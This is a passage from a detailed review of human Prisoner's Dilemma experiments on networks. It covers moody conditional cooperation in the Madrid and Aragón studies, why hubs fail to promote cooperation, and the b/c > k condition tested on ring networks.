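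The two sets of choices looked quite different. Grujić and colleagues fitted a straight line to each. With k for the number of cooperating neighbours, the probability of cooperating in the second fixed part was

$$p_C(k) = 0.381 + 0.091\,k \qquad\qquad p_D(k) = 0.149 - 0.013\,k$$

where the line on the left is for players who had just cooperated and the one on the right for players who had just defected. The next table gives the values of the fitted lines for both fixed parts.

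| Cooperating neighbours in the last round | 0 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fixed part, after cooperating | 44% | 50% | 57% |
| First fixed part, after defecting | 23% | 19% | 15% |
| Second fixed part, after cooperating | 38% | 65% | 93% |
| Second fixed part, after defecting | 15% | 11% | 7% |

People who had cooperated were more likely to do so again if their neighbours had cooperated too. People who had defected rarely returned to cooperating, and cooperative neighbours, if anything, made them slightly less likely to. Grujić and colleagues called this moody conditional cooperation, treating a player's last action as their mood. They suggest that people who defect among cooperators are exploiting them, and that people who cooperate among defectors are trying to get cooperation started. If so, much of what Traulsen and colleagues had counted as random exploration was deliberate.

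The straight lines are only approximate, since the one for cooperators in the second fixed part passes 100% at seven cooperating neighbours. Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues (2012), in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, later used a slightly flatter line, 0.38 + 0.62c, where c is the share of neighbours who cooperated. This line reaches exactly 100% when all neighbours cooperated.

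When Grujić and colleagues reshuffled the players' positions, the dependence on k vanished, so the influence of the neighbours passes the test that imitation failed. This test can't check the influence of a player's own last action, because reshuffling leaves each person's sequence of actions intact. Some of that apparent influence could come from lasting differences between players. If half the players cooperated with a probability of 40% in every round and the other half with a probability of 10%, and nobody reacted to anything, 34% of those who cooperated in one round would cooperate in the next, compared with 22% of those who defected. The difference would arise because those who cooperated in the last round would include a larger share of the more cooperative players.

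Grujić and colleagues partly dealt with this by repeating the fits without the players who nearly always did the same thing. In the first fixed part, when no neighbour had cooperated, the remaining players still cooperated 41% of the time after cooperating and 25% after defecting, a gap not much larger than the one in the imaginary example. The slopes are better evidence, because permanent differences between people who don't react to anything would not produce a slope. In the second fixed part, each additional cooperating neighbour raised the remaining players' probability of cooperating by 8 percentage points after they had cooperated and lowered it by about 1 point after they had defected.

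An experiment by Cassar, published in 2007 and mentioned in the thesis, provides independent support. The people in it, who played on small networks, also responded both to the number of cooperating neighbours and to their own previous action. Grujić and colleagues, however, believed they were the first to report the effect of a player's own last action.

They also considered a simpler explanation. Game theorists call a strategy GRIM if it cooperates until somebody defects and then defects for ever. If people had played a noisy version of GRIM, or had gradually learned to defect, the high probability of cooperating after cooperation would come only from the early rounds. But it was about the same in the last 20 rounds as in the first 20. The one clear change was in the first fixed part, where people became less likely to return to cooperation after defecting. (Models in which players learn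 from their own earnings can also generate the moody pattern.)

In the shuffled part, players who had just cooperated became less likely to continue when more of their neighbours had cooperated, the reverse of what they did on the fixed lattices. Grujić and colleagues infer that the moody pattern is a form of direct reciprocity, meaning that people return cooperation to those who gave it. Players in the shuffled part could not do this because their neighbours changed every round.

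A behavioural rule measured on beginners and used in a simulation may not describe the same people an hour later. The game, the payoffs and the people were the same in the two fixed parts, but the response to cooperating neighbours was more than four times as steep in the second part (0.091 per neighbour instead of 0.021). Grujić and colleagues attribute this difference to learning.

### One average player or several types

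The averages also hide large differences between players. Grujić and colleagues sorted the players into five types. Pure cooperators and pure defectors never changed their action. Mostly cooperators and mostly defectors chose the same action more than two-thirds of the time, whatever their neighbours did. The researchers classed everyone else as moody conditional cooperators.

| Type of player | First fixed part | Shuffled part | Second fixed part |
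|---|---|---|---|
| Pure defectors | 15 | 38 | 33 |
| Mostly defectors | 26 | 36 | 36 |
| Moody conditional cooperators | 125 | 92 | 91 |
| Mostly cooperators | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Pure cooperators | 1 | 1 | 6 |

Defectors of both kinds made up 24% of the players in the first fixed part and 41% in the second. The same 169 people played both parts, so many of them must have changed type. The types therefore describe how people played in one part of the experiment rather than lasting traits.

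Grujić and colleagues built two simulations from their measurements. The first, which they call the homogeneous model, gives every player the average lines and, as mentioned, settles at 28% cooperation for the first fixed part and 22% for the second. A short calculation shows where these numbers come from. If a share x of the players cooperates and everyone has about 8x cooperating neighbours, the share stays constant when

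$$x = x\,p_C(8x) + (1-x)\,p_D(8x)$$

The solutions are 27.7% for the first fixed part and 21.5% for the second, almost exactly what the simulations gave.

A model of this sort comes close to the observed level partly because of arithmetic. The lines summarise how often people cooperated in each situation, and averaging those frequencies over all the situations that occurred gives the overall share of cooperative choices, whatever caused those choices.

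The homogeneous model does worse on other features, such as the speed of the decline. Starting from 55% cooperation with the lines from the first fixed part, the calculation above gives 37% after one round, 30% after two and 28% after three. In the experiment, the decline took about 25 rounds. It was probably slower partly because people's behaviour after defecting changed gradually, which a model with constant probabilities leaves out.

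The model also produces players who are far too similar in their choices as well as their earnings. With the average lines from the second fixed part, the expected number of people who never cooperate in 58 rounds is less than 0.1, but 33 people in the experiment never cooperated.

Their second simulation, the heterogeneous model, contains the five types in the numbers they had counted, with the moody players following lines fitted to their own group. The level of cooperation hardly changes, at 28% and 23%, but the spread of earnings and the number of times each player cooperates come much closer to the experiment, especially in the second fixed part. The better fit for cooperation is not very surprising, because the researchers had used the players' cooperation to sort them into types. They had not used earnings, so the better fit there is stronger evidence for the model.

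Pure defectors clearly exist, because they would be very unlikely if everyone followed the average rule. The line between mostly defectors and moody players is less clear. A player who followed the moody players' average rule from the second fixed part and always had two cooperating neighbours would defect 71% of the time in the long run, which is above the two-thirds threshold for mostly defectors. The figure falls below that threshold only with four or more cooperating neighbours, which is rare at 20% cooperation.

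The proportions may also be specific to this group. In their 2014 comparison, Grujić and colleagues found no comparable number of pure defectors in the other two lattice experiments and called the difference puzzling. The thesis gives the players' age as a possible reason, since many in Madrid were between 20 and 25. A simulation that takes its mix of types from Madrid might therefore mispredict other groups, even if the same types exist everywhere.

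Grujić and colleagues also used the types to look for clusters. In the first fixed part, none of the three cooperators had another as a neighbour. In the second, the nine cooperators had an average of 1.33 cooperators among their neighbours, compared with 0.39 after reshuffling. Defectors had slightly fewer defectors around them than after reshuffling, with 1.66 instead of 1.92 in the first fixed part and 2.96 instead of 3.24 in the second. Grujić and colleagues point out that both patterns fit the mechanism behind network reciprocity, but that nine cooperators are too few to support a conclusion. The differences for defectors are also small, at less than two standard deviations of the reshuffled averages. It is also unclear whether cooperators ended up side by side by luck or people kept cooperating for 58 rounds because a neighbour did.

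### Why the types did not compete each other away

If people copied those who earned more, the better-paid types should have gradually replaced the others. Grujić and colleagues reported that all types earned similar amounts, particularly in the second fixed part, and took this as a sign that the mix of types might be stable.

Their later work gives less reason to think so. According to the 2014 comparison by Grujić and colleagues, players in the first fixed part earned clearly less the more they cooperated. The fitted line implies that the gap in earnings between someone who never cooperated and someone who cooperated in every round would be 64% of the average player's earnings. Some gap is inevitable, because a cooperator earns 7 cents for every 10 a defector earns with the same neighbours.

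Grujić, Cuesta and Sánchez (2012), in *On the coexistence of cooperators, defectors and conditional cooperators*, used a model to test whether a mixture of types could be stable. Each player is a mostly cooperator, a mostly defector or a moody conditional cooperator. Groups of players play the repeated game for a very long time, and types that earn more than average become more common. A stable mixture can exist when the groups are pairs. With probabilities close to the measured ones, it contains 11% cooperators, 39% defectors and 50% moody players, similar to the 5%, 41% and 54% in the second fixed part.

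Unfortunately, this resemblance does not survive a closer look. With the probabilities actually measured in either fixed part, the stable mixture is gone. It becomes harder to find as groups grow, and for five players the researchers could not find one at all. For very large groups they proved that none exists. If mostly defectors defect with probability p, mostly cooperators cooperate with the same probability, and κ is the overall share of cooperative choices, then in this game defectors earn more than cooperators by

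$$(2p-1)\,\kappa\,(T-R)$$

per opponent and round, which is always positive when p is above one half. With the measured p of 0.83 and cooperation at 20%, the difference is 0.4 cents per opponent. Against eight neighbours that makes about 3 cents a round, or €1.84 over 58 rounds.

The players in Madrid each had eight neighbours, who had neighbours of their own, so neither pairs nor very large groups match their situation exactly. The better approximation is probably the large group, where the three types cannot all survive in the long run. The mixture in the experiment may have lasted because 58 rounds were too few for a small difference in earnings to matter, or because people do not choose how to play by comparing earnings.

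### When neighbours' earnings are hidden

Reshuffling can only reveal patterns in choices people have already made. Grujić and Lenaerts instead changed what people could see. The earlier comparison of the two slopes showed that people reacted more strongly to a difference in earnings when the screen displayed their neighbours' earnings.

The effect on choices is moderate. When a neighbour who had played the other action earned the same as the player, the fitted probability of switching was 29% in both treatments. When that neighbour earned 10 points more, it was 44% with earnings visible and 35% with earnings hidden. Under imitate-the-best, a player whose best-paid neighbour had played the other action and earned 10 points more would always switch.

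The moody pattern appeared in both treatments, so people do not need to see their neighbours' earnings to produce it. A player who had cooperated in the last round was 35 percentage points more likely to cooperate than one who had defected, while each cooperating neighbour added only 2.7 points. This estimate assumes that cooperating neighbours have the same effect on players who last cooperated as on those who last defected. The plotted averages show that the effect differs between the two groups, which is the distinctive part of the moody pattern.

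Imitate-the-best remains a poor description of how people play, so these results only qualify the 2010 conclusion. But the stronger claim Grujić and colleagues made in 2014, that players do not seem to take their neighbours' payoffs into account, no longer holds. Players in Madrid could well have shown a gradual response to earnings too. It would mostly have led them to copy defectors, which is the kind of copying the reshuffling test is least able to detect.

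Copying the best-paid neighbour would also not have helped cooperation. With other things equal, players who saw their neighbours' earnings were about 4 percentage points less likely to cooperate than those who did not. This small effect is uncertain, because the analysis treats every choice as independent, and Grujić and Lenaerts found no significant difference when they compared how often each participant cooperated. But the direction makes sense. Defectors earned significantly more than cooperators in both treatments, so people who look at earnings will usually see a defector ahead. In Nowak and May's simulation, imitation helps cooperation because cooperators inside a cluster are often the best-paid players around, but imitation reduces cooperation where no clusters form.

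Grujić and Lenaerts analysed average behaviour and left differences between individuals to later work, so their results don't show what share of people imitate. The average curve would look much the same if everyone were slightly inclined to copy better-paid neighbours, or if a minority copied them consistently while the rest ignored earnings.

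## 1,229 players on a lattice and a heterogeneous network

Everyone on the lattices in Germany and Madrid had the same number of neighbours, but simulations had produced their highest levels of cooperation on heterogeneous networks, where most players have few links and a few hubs have very many. In December 2011, 1,229 school pupils in the Spanish region of Aragón played a Prisoner's Dilemma, about half of them on a lattice and half on a heterogeneous network. Two theories made opposite predictions about the difference in cooperation between the networks.

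### Why hubs help simulated cooperators

The first prediction comes from Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco's *Scale-free networks provide a unifying framework for the emergence of cooperation* (2005). In their simulations, according to *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?*, cooperation became the dominant behaviour on scale-free networks across the whole range of payoffs. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006) then compared networks of differing heterogeneity and found that more heterogeneity generally favours cooperation in three social dilemmas.

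Masuda (2007) explains in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation* that the mechanism works through income. The pupils in Aragón played for the same payoffs as those in Madrid: 10 for defecting against a cooperator, 7 for mutual cooperation and 0 otherwise. With these payoffs, a cooperating hub with 16 neighbours, 12 of whom cooperate, earns 84. A neighbouring defector with only two neighbours, both cooperators, earns 20. Under the replicator rule, the defector looks at the hub half the time and then copies it with a probability of 64/160, or 40%, where 160 is the largest possible payoff difference (10 for each of the hub's links). The hub never copies the defector, because the defector earned less. Every neighbour that switches to cooperation adds 7 to the hub's income.

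A defecting hub earns even more at first. With 12 cooperating neighbours it earns 120, but its neighbours soon copy it, and the hub loses 10 for each one that switches to defection. When only one neighbour still cooperates, the hub earns 10. If that neighbour has three other neighbours who all cooperate, it earns 21, and the hub may copy it. A hub therefore tends to keep cooperating but not to keep defecting. Scale-free networks are usually built by linking new players to those who already have many links. Hubs in networks built this way are often neighbours, so cooperating hubs also support one another.

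The defecting hub can take a long time to become a cooperator. In this example, it has to pick the one cooperator out of 16 neighbours and then copy it with a probability of 11/160, which happens about once in 230 rounds. Such delays hardly mattered in Masuda's simulations, which ran for 5,000 rounds, but human players usually stop after about 50.

All of this depends on adding up payoffs over links. Masuda showed how strongly by charging every player a participation cost for each link. Players pay it whether they cooperate or defect, so the dilemma is unchanged. On a lattice, everyone pays the same amount, so payoff differences don't change either. On a heterogeneous network, hubs pay the most. At 5 per link, the cooperating hub above keeps only 4 of its 84 and the small defector keeps 10 of its 20, so the hub might now copy the defector.

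In the simulations, which set R at 1, a cost of 0.24 per link was enough to reverse the direction in which actions spread, so that they went from players with few links to the hubs. At a cost of 0.3, scale-free networks produced more cooperation than a random network in which every player had the same number of links, but only for T/R up to about 1.4, just below the T/R of 1.43 in the Aragón experiment, and at a cost of 1 they no longer had an advantage. Masuda also cites earlier simulations in which averaging payoffs over links, instead of adding them, weakened the effect of hubs.

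The advantage also depends on the update rule. *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?* reports that it depends strongly on the details of the dynamics. *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks* (2026), which simulates a related game with larger groups, finds that the hubs' payoff advantage becomes fragile once players also conform to their neighbors. The prediction that people would cooperate more on a heterogeneous network therefore assumed that they would notice total earnings and copy players who had more.

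### A prediction from measured behaviour

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues made the rival prediction in early 2012, in the paper that re-expressed the Madrid measurements in terms of how players respond to the share of their neighbours who cooperate. They replaced imitation with three types of player: mostly cooperators, mostly defectors and moody conditional cooperators. They argued that if people are a mixture of these types, every network produces the same level of cooperation.

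Their calculation is a mean-field one, which means that it gives every player a neighbourhood with the same share of cooperators as the whole population. Call that share c. If ρ stands for the proportion of each type and P for its probability of cooperating, with X for the moody players, then

$$c = \rho_C P_C + \rho_D P_D + \rho_X P_X$$

Mostly cooperators and mostly defectors have fixed probabilities. A moody player who has just cooperated does so again with probability d + γc, and one who has just defected returns to cooperation with probability a + βc. From one round to the next,

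$$P_X(t+1) = (d + \gamma c)\,P_X(t) + (a + \beta c)\,[1 - P_X(t)]$$

Once behaviour has settled, P no longer changes, and the second equation gives

$$P_X = \frac{a + \beta c}{1 + a - d + (\beta - \gamma)\,c}$$

To compare the model with the course of the Madrid experiment, the paper uses d = 0.345, γ = 0.64, a = 0.224 and β = −0.072, with 5.3% mostly cooperators, 58.6% mostly defectors and 36.1% moody players. Mostly cooperators cooperate two-thirds of the time and mostly defectors one-third. Both equations then hold at c = 0.344, so the predicted cooperation level is about 34%. At that level, moody players cooperate with probability 0.199/0.634 = 0.314. Mostly cooperators contribute 0.035 to the total, mostly defectors 0.195 and moody players 0.113.

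This number is uncertain because it assumes that mostly defectors cooperate one-third of the time, which is the upper limit for that category. The mostly defectors in Madrid cooperated only about 17% of the time, and using that figure lowers the answer to 24%. The paper's other set of coefficients, with the same proportions, also gives 24%. The equations therefore predict a low level of cooperation, roughly between a quarter and a third.

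The prediction that the network makes no difference is much firmer. The equations do not include payoffs, so a hub's high income cannot attract imitators. The moody players respond to the share of their neighbours who cooperate, so whether they have two neighbours or sixteen does not matter. Clustering could still make a difference, because the equations assume that cooperators and defectors have equally cooperative neighbours.

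To see how much clustering would matter, write r for assortment, the average share of cooperating neighbours that cooperators have minus the share that defectors have. If all players are moody and have equally many neighbours, assortment adds

$$c\,(1-c)\,(\gamma - \beta)\,r$$

to the share who cooperate in the next round. With the coefficients from Madrid's second fixed part (γ = 0.62 and β = −0.1) and 30% cooperation, this comes to 0.15r. Cooperators whose neighbourhoods were 10 percentage points more cooperative than those of defectors would raise cooperation by only 1.5 points in the next round. Clusters of moody players also cannot recruit defectors as they would under imitation, because cooperative neighbours help players to keep cooperating but do nothing to win back those who have defected.

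Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues checked the calculation by simulating 10,000 players in a well-mixed population, on a lattice, on a random network and on a scale-free network. The level of cooperation was indistinguishable across the four. The network strongly affected only how earnings were spread among the players, and it slightly affected the first few rounds.

They suggested that networks may be irrelevant under any rule that ignores neighbours' payoffs, since simulations with players who make the best reply had shown no network effect either. That is probably too general, because how people respond to their neighbours' actions also matters. In *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks*, strong conformity makes players less sensitive to payoffs, yet it promotes cooperation under usually unfavourable conditions on scale-free networks, but not on regular ones.

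The model also cannot predict what happens when the payoffs change. The payoffs affect it only through coefficients measured in an experiment, and nobody knew how those coefficients depended on the payoffs.

### The experiment in Aragón

Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) tested both predictions in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*. The rival prediction appeared after the experiment, but its coefficients came from Madrid. The players were 17- and 18-year-old pupils from 42 schools. They played simultaneously on 20 December 2011 in their schools' computer rooms, with teachers supervising. The software assigned positions at random, so classmates were unlikely to be neighbours in the game.

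The 25 by 25 lattice had 625 pupils, each with four neighbours. The other 604 played on a heterogeneous network, where each had between 2 and 16 neighbours and the share of players with k neighbours was proportional to k^−2.7. Everyone played 51 rounds with fixed neighbours and then 59 rounds of the shuffled control, in which they kept the same number of neighbours. As in Madrid, the instructions described the two actions as colours.

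On both networks, about 60% of the pupils cooperated at the start. Cooperation quickly dropped to about 40% and then declined more slowly to about 30%. The two curves were nearly identical, though cooperation was slightly lower on the lattice. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues attribute this gap to a small difference in the first round. In the control, cooperation was already low when play began.

The simulations with hubs therefore mispredicted both the level of cooperation and the effect of the network. The mean-field model predicted the effect correctly, and its range of 24% to 34% includes the observed level. It also correctly predicted the sharp initial drop. With the coefficients that lead to 34%, cooperation falls from 59% in the first round to 49%, 42%, 38%, 36% and 35% in the next five. It then barely changes in the model, whereas the pupils' cooperation kept falling until the end.

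Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues suggest that some moody players became defectors, in a looser form of the GRIM strategy. They looked at ten rounds at a time and counted the pupils whose cooperation was below some threshold, and the number grew whichever threshold they chose. This fits their explanation, but it would also happen if everyone became a little less cooperative each round. In Madrid's first fixed part, players had become less likely over time to return to cooperation after defecting, which would produce the same slow decline.

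### How the pupils decided

The mean-field model predicted the network's effect correctly, although it described individuals rather inaccurately. The table compares the model's probability of cooperating, taken from the Madrid experiment, with the lines that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues fitted to the pupils' choices. Here c now stands for the share of a player's neighbours who cooperated in the last round.

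| | After cooperating | After defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Model, from Madrid's second fixed part | 0.38 + 0.62c | 0.15 − 0.10c |
| Pupils on the lattice | 0.46 + 0.12c | 0.35 − 0.15c |
| Pupils on the heterogeneous network | 0.48 + 0.13c | 0.31 − 0.03c |

Pupils who had cooperated responded to cooperative neighbours only about a fifth as strongly as the model assumed. Their response was much closer to that of the Madrid players in the first fixed part, where the slope, converted to the same scale, was 0.17. Both groups were beginners, while the model was based on the behaviour of people who had already played more than a hundred rounds.

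The weak response helps explain the absence of a network effect, because a population that hardly reacts to its neighbours will behave in much the same way on any network. With the lattice coefficients and 30% cooperation, the assortment term falls from 0.15r to 0.06r. Even if cooperators' neighbourhoods were 20 percentage points more cooperative than defectors', this would add only about one point of cooperation in the next round.

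Solving for the level at which cooperation stays constant gives 37% with the lines from the lattice and 39% with those from the heterogeneous network. Both are above the final 30% because the lines average over all 51 rounds, including the early, more cooperative ones.

The pupils' own last action seems to matter more than their neighbours' actions, but part of this effect may come from the software. If a pupil took longer than 20 seconds, the computer chose instead and repeated the pupil's last action 90% of the time. It made about 10% of all choices, far more than in Madrid. When 30% of the neighbours cooperate, the fitted lines for the lattice give a probability of cooperating of 49% after cooperation and 31% after defection. If the fits include the computer's choices, and if these were spread evenly, the gap is 12 points rather than 19 for the pupils' own choices, and the slopes are only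 about a tenth steeper. Lasting differences between individuals would account for some of the remaining gap. Reshuffling the players' positions removed the response to neighbours, as it had in Madrid.

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues also compared how often individual pupils cooperated on the two networks. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions, gave a p-value of 0.995, but the test seems to have compared the heights of histogram bars instead of the pupils' cooperation rates. The reported mean is 0.037 on both networks, although the pupils cooperated in well over a quarter of the rounds. A mean of 0.037 is what 27 bars would have if their heights added up to one. The p-value also fits samples of fewer than thirty numbers. With 600 pupils on each side, the reported gap of 0.107 would have given a p-value of about 0.002. The similar curves and fitted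 lines are better evidence that the pupils behaved the same way on both networks.

### Did hubs behave differently?

A pupil with 12 cooperating neighbours could earn 36 more per round by defecting, while one with two cooperating neighbours could earn only 6 more. Even so, average cooperation showed no clear trend with the number of neighbours. It seemed to fall slightly as that number rose from two to four, mainly in the control, but the differences in the fixed part were not statistically significant. The moody pattern also appeared in each group of pupils with two, three and four neighbours.

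These results provide little evidence about hubs, because there were so few. The stated distribution implies that about 345 of the 604 pupils had two neighbours and only about 17 had ten or more. Individual rates of cooperation ranged from almost never to almost always, so an average over 17 people could easily be off by several percentage points. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues acknowledge this and add that even a much larger network would have few players at the highest degrees.

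The hubs were also small compared with those in the simulations. The largest hub in one of Masuda's scale-free networks of 5,000 players would, by the usual estimate, have nearly 300 neighbours. A hub with 16 neighbours can directly influence only a small part of a population of 604. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues based their expectation of high cooperation on published simulations, most of which had larger hubs and ran for many more rounds. A simulation on the pupils' own network, stopped after 51 rounds, would have been a fairer comparison.

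### Earnings per link instead of total earnings

A more serious problem is that the software rescaled the neighbours' earnings before showing them to the pupils. After each round, each pupil saw their neighbours' actions and earnings, but each neighbour's total had been divided by that neighbour's number of links and multiplied by the pupil's own number of links. The table shows the effect on the hub and the small defector from the earlier example.

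| | Total earned | Earned per link | Shown to a pupil with 2 links | Shown to a pupil with 16 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating hub, 12 of 16 neighbours cooperating | 84 | 5.25 | 10.5 | 84 |
| Defector with 2 cooperating neighbours | 20 | 10 | 20 | 160 |

The hub actually earned 84, more than four times the defector's 20. But the defector saw a neighbour who had cooperated and earned 10.5, about half its own earnings, while the hub saw a neighbour who had defected and earned 160, nearly twice its own. A pupil at the hub who copied better-paid neighbours would therefore have copied the defector, the opposite of what would happen in Santos and Pacheco's simulations.

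Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues paid the pupils according to their total earnings, so hubs did have a financial advantage, but their neighbours could not see it. The researchers rescaled the earnings shown to neighbours so that nobody could guess how many links a neighbour had. This aim was reasonable, but the rescaling prevented the hub mechanism from working. The matching simulation is one with averaged payoffs, in which hubs are not expected to help cooperation much, so the experiment doesn't contradict the simulations on this point.

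The experiment's other findings partly address this objection. The pupils' next action did not depend on the largest difference in earnings per link between cooperating and defecting players in the neighbourhood. If people ignore their neighbours' earnings, it makes no difference how the screen displays them. Cooperation also fell to the same level on the lattice as on the heterogeneous network, even though everyone on the lattice had four links and rescaling changed nothing.

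Grujić and Lenaerts hid neighbours' earnings from some players and found that people do not ignore them altogether. It is still unknown whether the pupils would have copied a hub with a visible income of 84.

There is good reason to doubt that the pupils would have copied the hub. Dercole, Della Rossa and Piccardi (2019) argue in *Direct reciprocity and model-predictive rationality explain network reciprocity over social ties* that imitation is not rational when players interact with only a few others. The hub earned 84 because it had 12 cooperating neighbours. A pupil with two links who copied it could earn at most 14, less than the 20 the pupil had just earned by defecting. The pupils knew that the number of neighbours varied, because the tutorial explained the rescaling using the example of a neighbour with fewer links. A sensible player would therefore discount a hub's total income, while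 a player following the replicator rule would take it at face value.

### One run, a late control and teenage players

Each network had only one run, and the pupils could influence one another, so the experiment gives two independent outcomes, not 1,229. Even if the pupils had not influenced one another, the difference in cooperation between the two networks in a given round would have a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points. The experiment could have missed a difference of 5 points, but not a change from 30% cooperators to a majority, unless the heterogeneous network was one on which some runs end in cooperation and others in defection.

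In their 2014 comparison, Grujić and colleagues defended single runs because repeating an experiment with hundreds of people in the same hour would take enormous effort and money. They added that the number of sessions should not matter much, since each player's situation is the same either way. This is a fair point about individual decisions, of which there were tens of thousands, but it does not help with the outcome for a whole network.

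Suri and Watts (2010), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, instead ran 113 small experiments online. In their main series, 24 people played a public goods game on one of five networks, ranging from separate, fully connected groups to a random network in which all players had the same number of neighbours. The network had no significant effect on average contributions. They also added artificial players who always contributed everything or nothing, and found that the positive effect of a cooperative player reached only direct neighbours. These repeated runs make it less likely that the Aragón result was a fluke, at least for clustering. They don't show whether hubs matter, because neither the separate groups nor the random network had any.

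As in Madrid, the control came after the fixed part, so its low cooperation could come from experience instead of shuffling. The pupils did not play a second fixed part, which would have helped to separate these effects. Many more pupils never or almost never cooperated in the control than in the fixed part. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues offer two explanations: the control began with less cooperation, and retaliation is pointless when neighbours change every round.

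The comparison between the lattice and the heterogeneous network doesn't have this problem, because the software assigned pupils at random and both groups started with fixed neighbours and no experience. The claim that hubs did not help is therefore better supported than the claim that fixed neighbours did not help. However, the two networks also differed in their average number of neighbours, which was 4 on the lattice, while the stated distribution implies 3.2 on the heterogeneous network.

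The players' age may also matter. *OUR RESULTS*, a page by BIFI, the Zaragoza institute that helped run the experiment, describes a later study by Gutiérrez-Roig, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues. Children aged 10 to 16 were strongly influenced by their neighbours, adults were more persistent in their choices, and older people cooperated more. The pupils in the experiment, aged 17 and 18, were close to the change from child to adult behaviour. The institute concludes that the mechanisms behind cooperation do not depend on age after adolescence, which would make it reasonable to use the pupils' behaviour as a guide to that of adults. They are still a narrow sample, and *Social Physics* (2026) warns against treating convenient groups of students as representative of humanity.

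Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues drew a broad policy conclusion, that "imposing a network structure might be a sterile effort". The experiment supports this for teenagers who play one action against all their neighbours, at one set of payoffs and without seeing who earns the most in total. The researchers expected different results if people could choose their partners.

### Three lattice experiments side by side

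In 2014, Grujić and colleagues, including researchers from the German, Madrid and Aragón experiments, compared how people made decisions in the three experiments. They analysed the parts played on lattices with fixed neighbours, which contained about 46,000 choices by 1,034 people. The pupils in Aragón made 70% of those choices. The team applied the same tests to each experiment separately.

The experiments differed in more than size. The German students played a strict Prisoner's Dilemma, in which cooperating among defectors costs money, and their instructions used the labels "cooperative" and "non-cooperative" for the actions instead of colours. In Madrid, a player's neighbours were often neighbours of one another, which never happens on a lattice with four neighbours each. Similar results in all three experiments would therefore be hard to attribute to one detail of the design.

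In all three, cooperation began between 55% and 70% and ended between 15% and 35%, and players who cooperated more earned less. The fitted earnings gap between someone who never cooperated and someone who always did was 61% of average earnings in Germany, 50% in Aragón and 64% in Madrid.

Grujić and colleagues tested three rules. Imitate-the-best again matched choices about as often after reshuffling as before, and the Fermi curve fitted only the German data well. The third rule, moody conditional cooperation, appeared in all three experiments. After cooperating, the students in Germany responded far more strongly to cooperative neighbours than the other groups did, and they rarely went on cooperating when surrounded by defectors. Grujić and colleagues attribute the second result to the cost of cooperating with defectors in the strict game or to the wording of the instructions.

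Simulated moody players can produce a Fermi-like curve, but those who follow the Fermi rule do not produce the moody pattern. This evidence comes mainly from the German data, because the data from Madrid and Aragón showed no clear Fermi curve.

"Payoff irrelevance" can only refer to the neighbours' payoffs. On a lattice, a cooperator earns 7 times the number of cooperating neighbours and a defector earns 10 times that number (the German payoffs follow a similar formula). Players who react to their neighbours' actions will therefore often make the same choices as players who react to their own earnings. The heterogeneous network could help to distinguish these two kinds of player, because a pupil with two cooperating neighbours out of two earns less in total than one with four out of eight. Grujić and colleagues left that network out of this comparison.

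The comparison provides more evidence about individual decisions than about networks, because all three data sets come from lattices with fixed neighbours. Grujić and colleagues based their conclusion that the lattice does not affect cooperation on other experiments, in which people without a fixed network cooperated at similar levels. They answered the frequent criticism that lattice experiments were too small by pointing out that behaviour followed the same pattern with 16, 169 and 625 players.

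They said less about the choice of payoffs. In a 2013 review, David Rand and Martin Nowak had suggested that networks might promote cooperation if the benefits were higher. Grujić and colleagues replied that higher benefits would weaken the dilemma, but agreed that somebody should run the experiment.

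## Ring networks that meet the theoretical condition for cooperation

In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) soon ran the experiment that Grujić and colleagues had called for. They placed people on rings, where each player's neighbours are the nearest players on either side. They chose the payoffs so that only some rings met a condition from evolutionary game theory, b/c > k, where b is the benefit of cooperating, c is its cost and k is the number of neighbours. On the rings that met it, cooperation remained stable when neighbours were fixed and declined when they changed every round. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had previously shown that a fixed network could stabilise human cooperation.

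### Why the benefit must exceed the number of neighbours

The condition comes from *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006). Its simulated players follow death-birth updating, in which neighbours compete to replace a player's action. Every player has k neighbours, the network has many more than k players, selection is weak, and players never explore by choosing actions at random.

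A ring in which each player has two neighbours is the easiest case. Suppose that cooperating costs 10 points per neighbour and gives each neighbour 40. Where a row of cooperators meets a row of defectors, only the two players at the border can change. The border cooperator sits between a cooperator who earns 2 × 40 − 20 = 60 points and a defector who earns 40. The border defector sits between a cooperator who earns 40 − 20 = 20 and a defector who earns nothing. Both are therefore more likely to end up cooperating than they would be if earnings did not matter. If the benefit is only 20 points, the two neighbours earn the same in each case, 20 points each in the first and 0 in the second. Cooperation therefore tends to spread only if the benefit is more than twice the cost (b/c > 2).

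For larger k, Ohtsuki and colleagues compare a cooperator and a defector who compete for the same empty place. Their earnings are

$$P_C = b\,(k-1)\,q_{C|C} - ck \qquad\qquad P_D = b\,(k-1)\,q_{C|D}$$

where q is the chance that another neighbour of the cooperator (on the left) or of the defector (on the right) cooperates. The formulas omit the benefit from the empty place because it is the same for both rivals. Under weak selection, clustering settles at the point where (k − 1)(q_{C|C} − q_{C|D}) = 1, so the cooperator has on average one more cooperating neighbour than the defector. That neighbour is worth b, while cooperating costs ck. The cooperator earns more if b exceeds ck, which is the rule.

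Ohtsuki and colleagues used pair approximation, which tracks pairs of neighbours but not larger patterns. The review *Games on graphs* calls this method inexact in general, but says that exact methods later confirmed the rule.

"Favoured" has a narrow meaning here. It means that a single cooperator among N − 1 defectors has a better chance of taking over the whole network than 1/N, the chance it would have if earnings did not matter. In a network of 500, a chance of 0.3% is enough. When exploration is very rare, the rule also tells us whether cooperators make up more than half of the population in the long run. A formula from Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, puts their average share at

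$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\beta N}{4}\,(b - ck)$$

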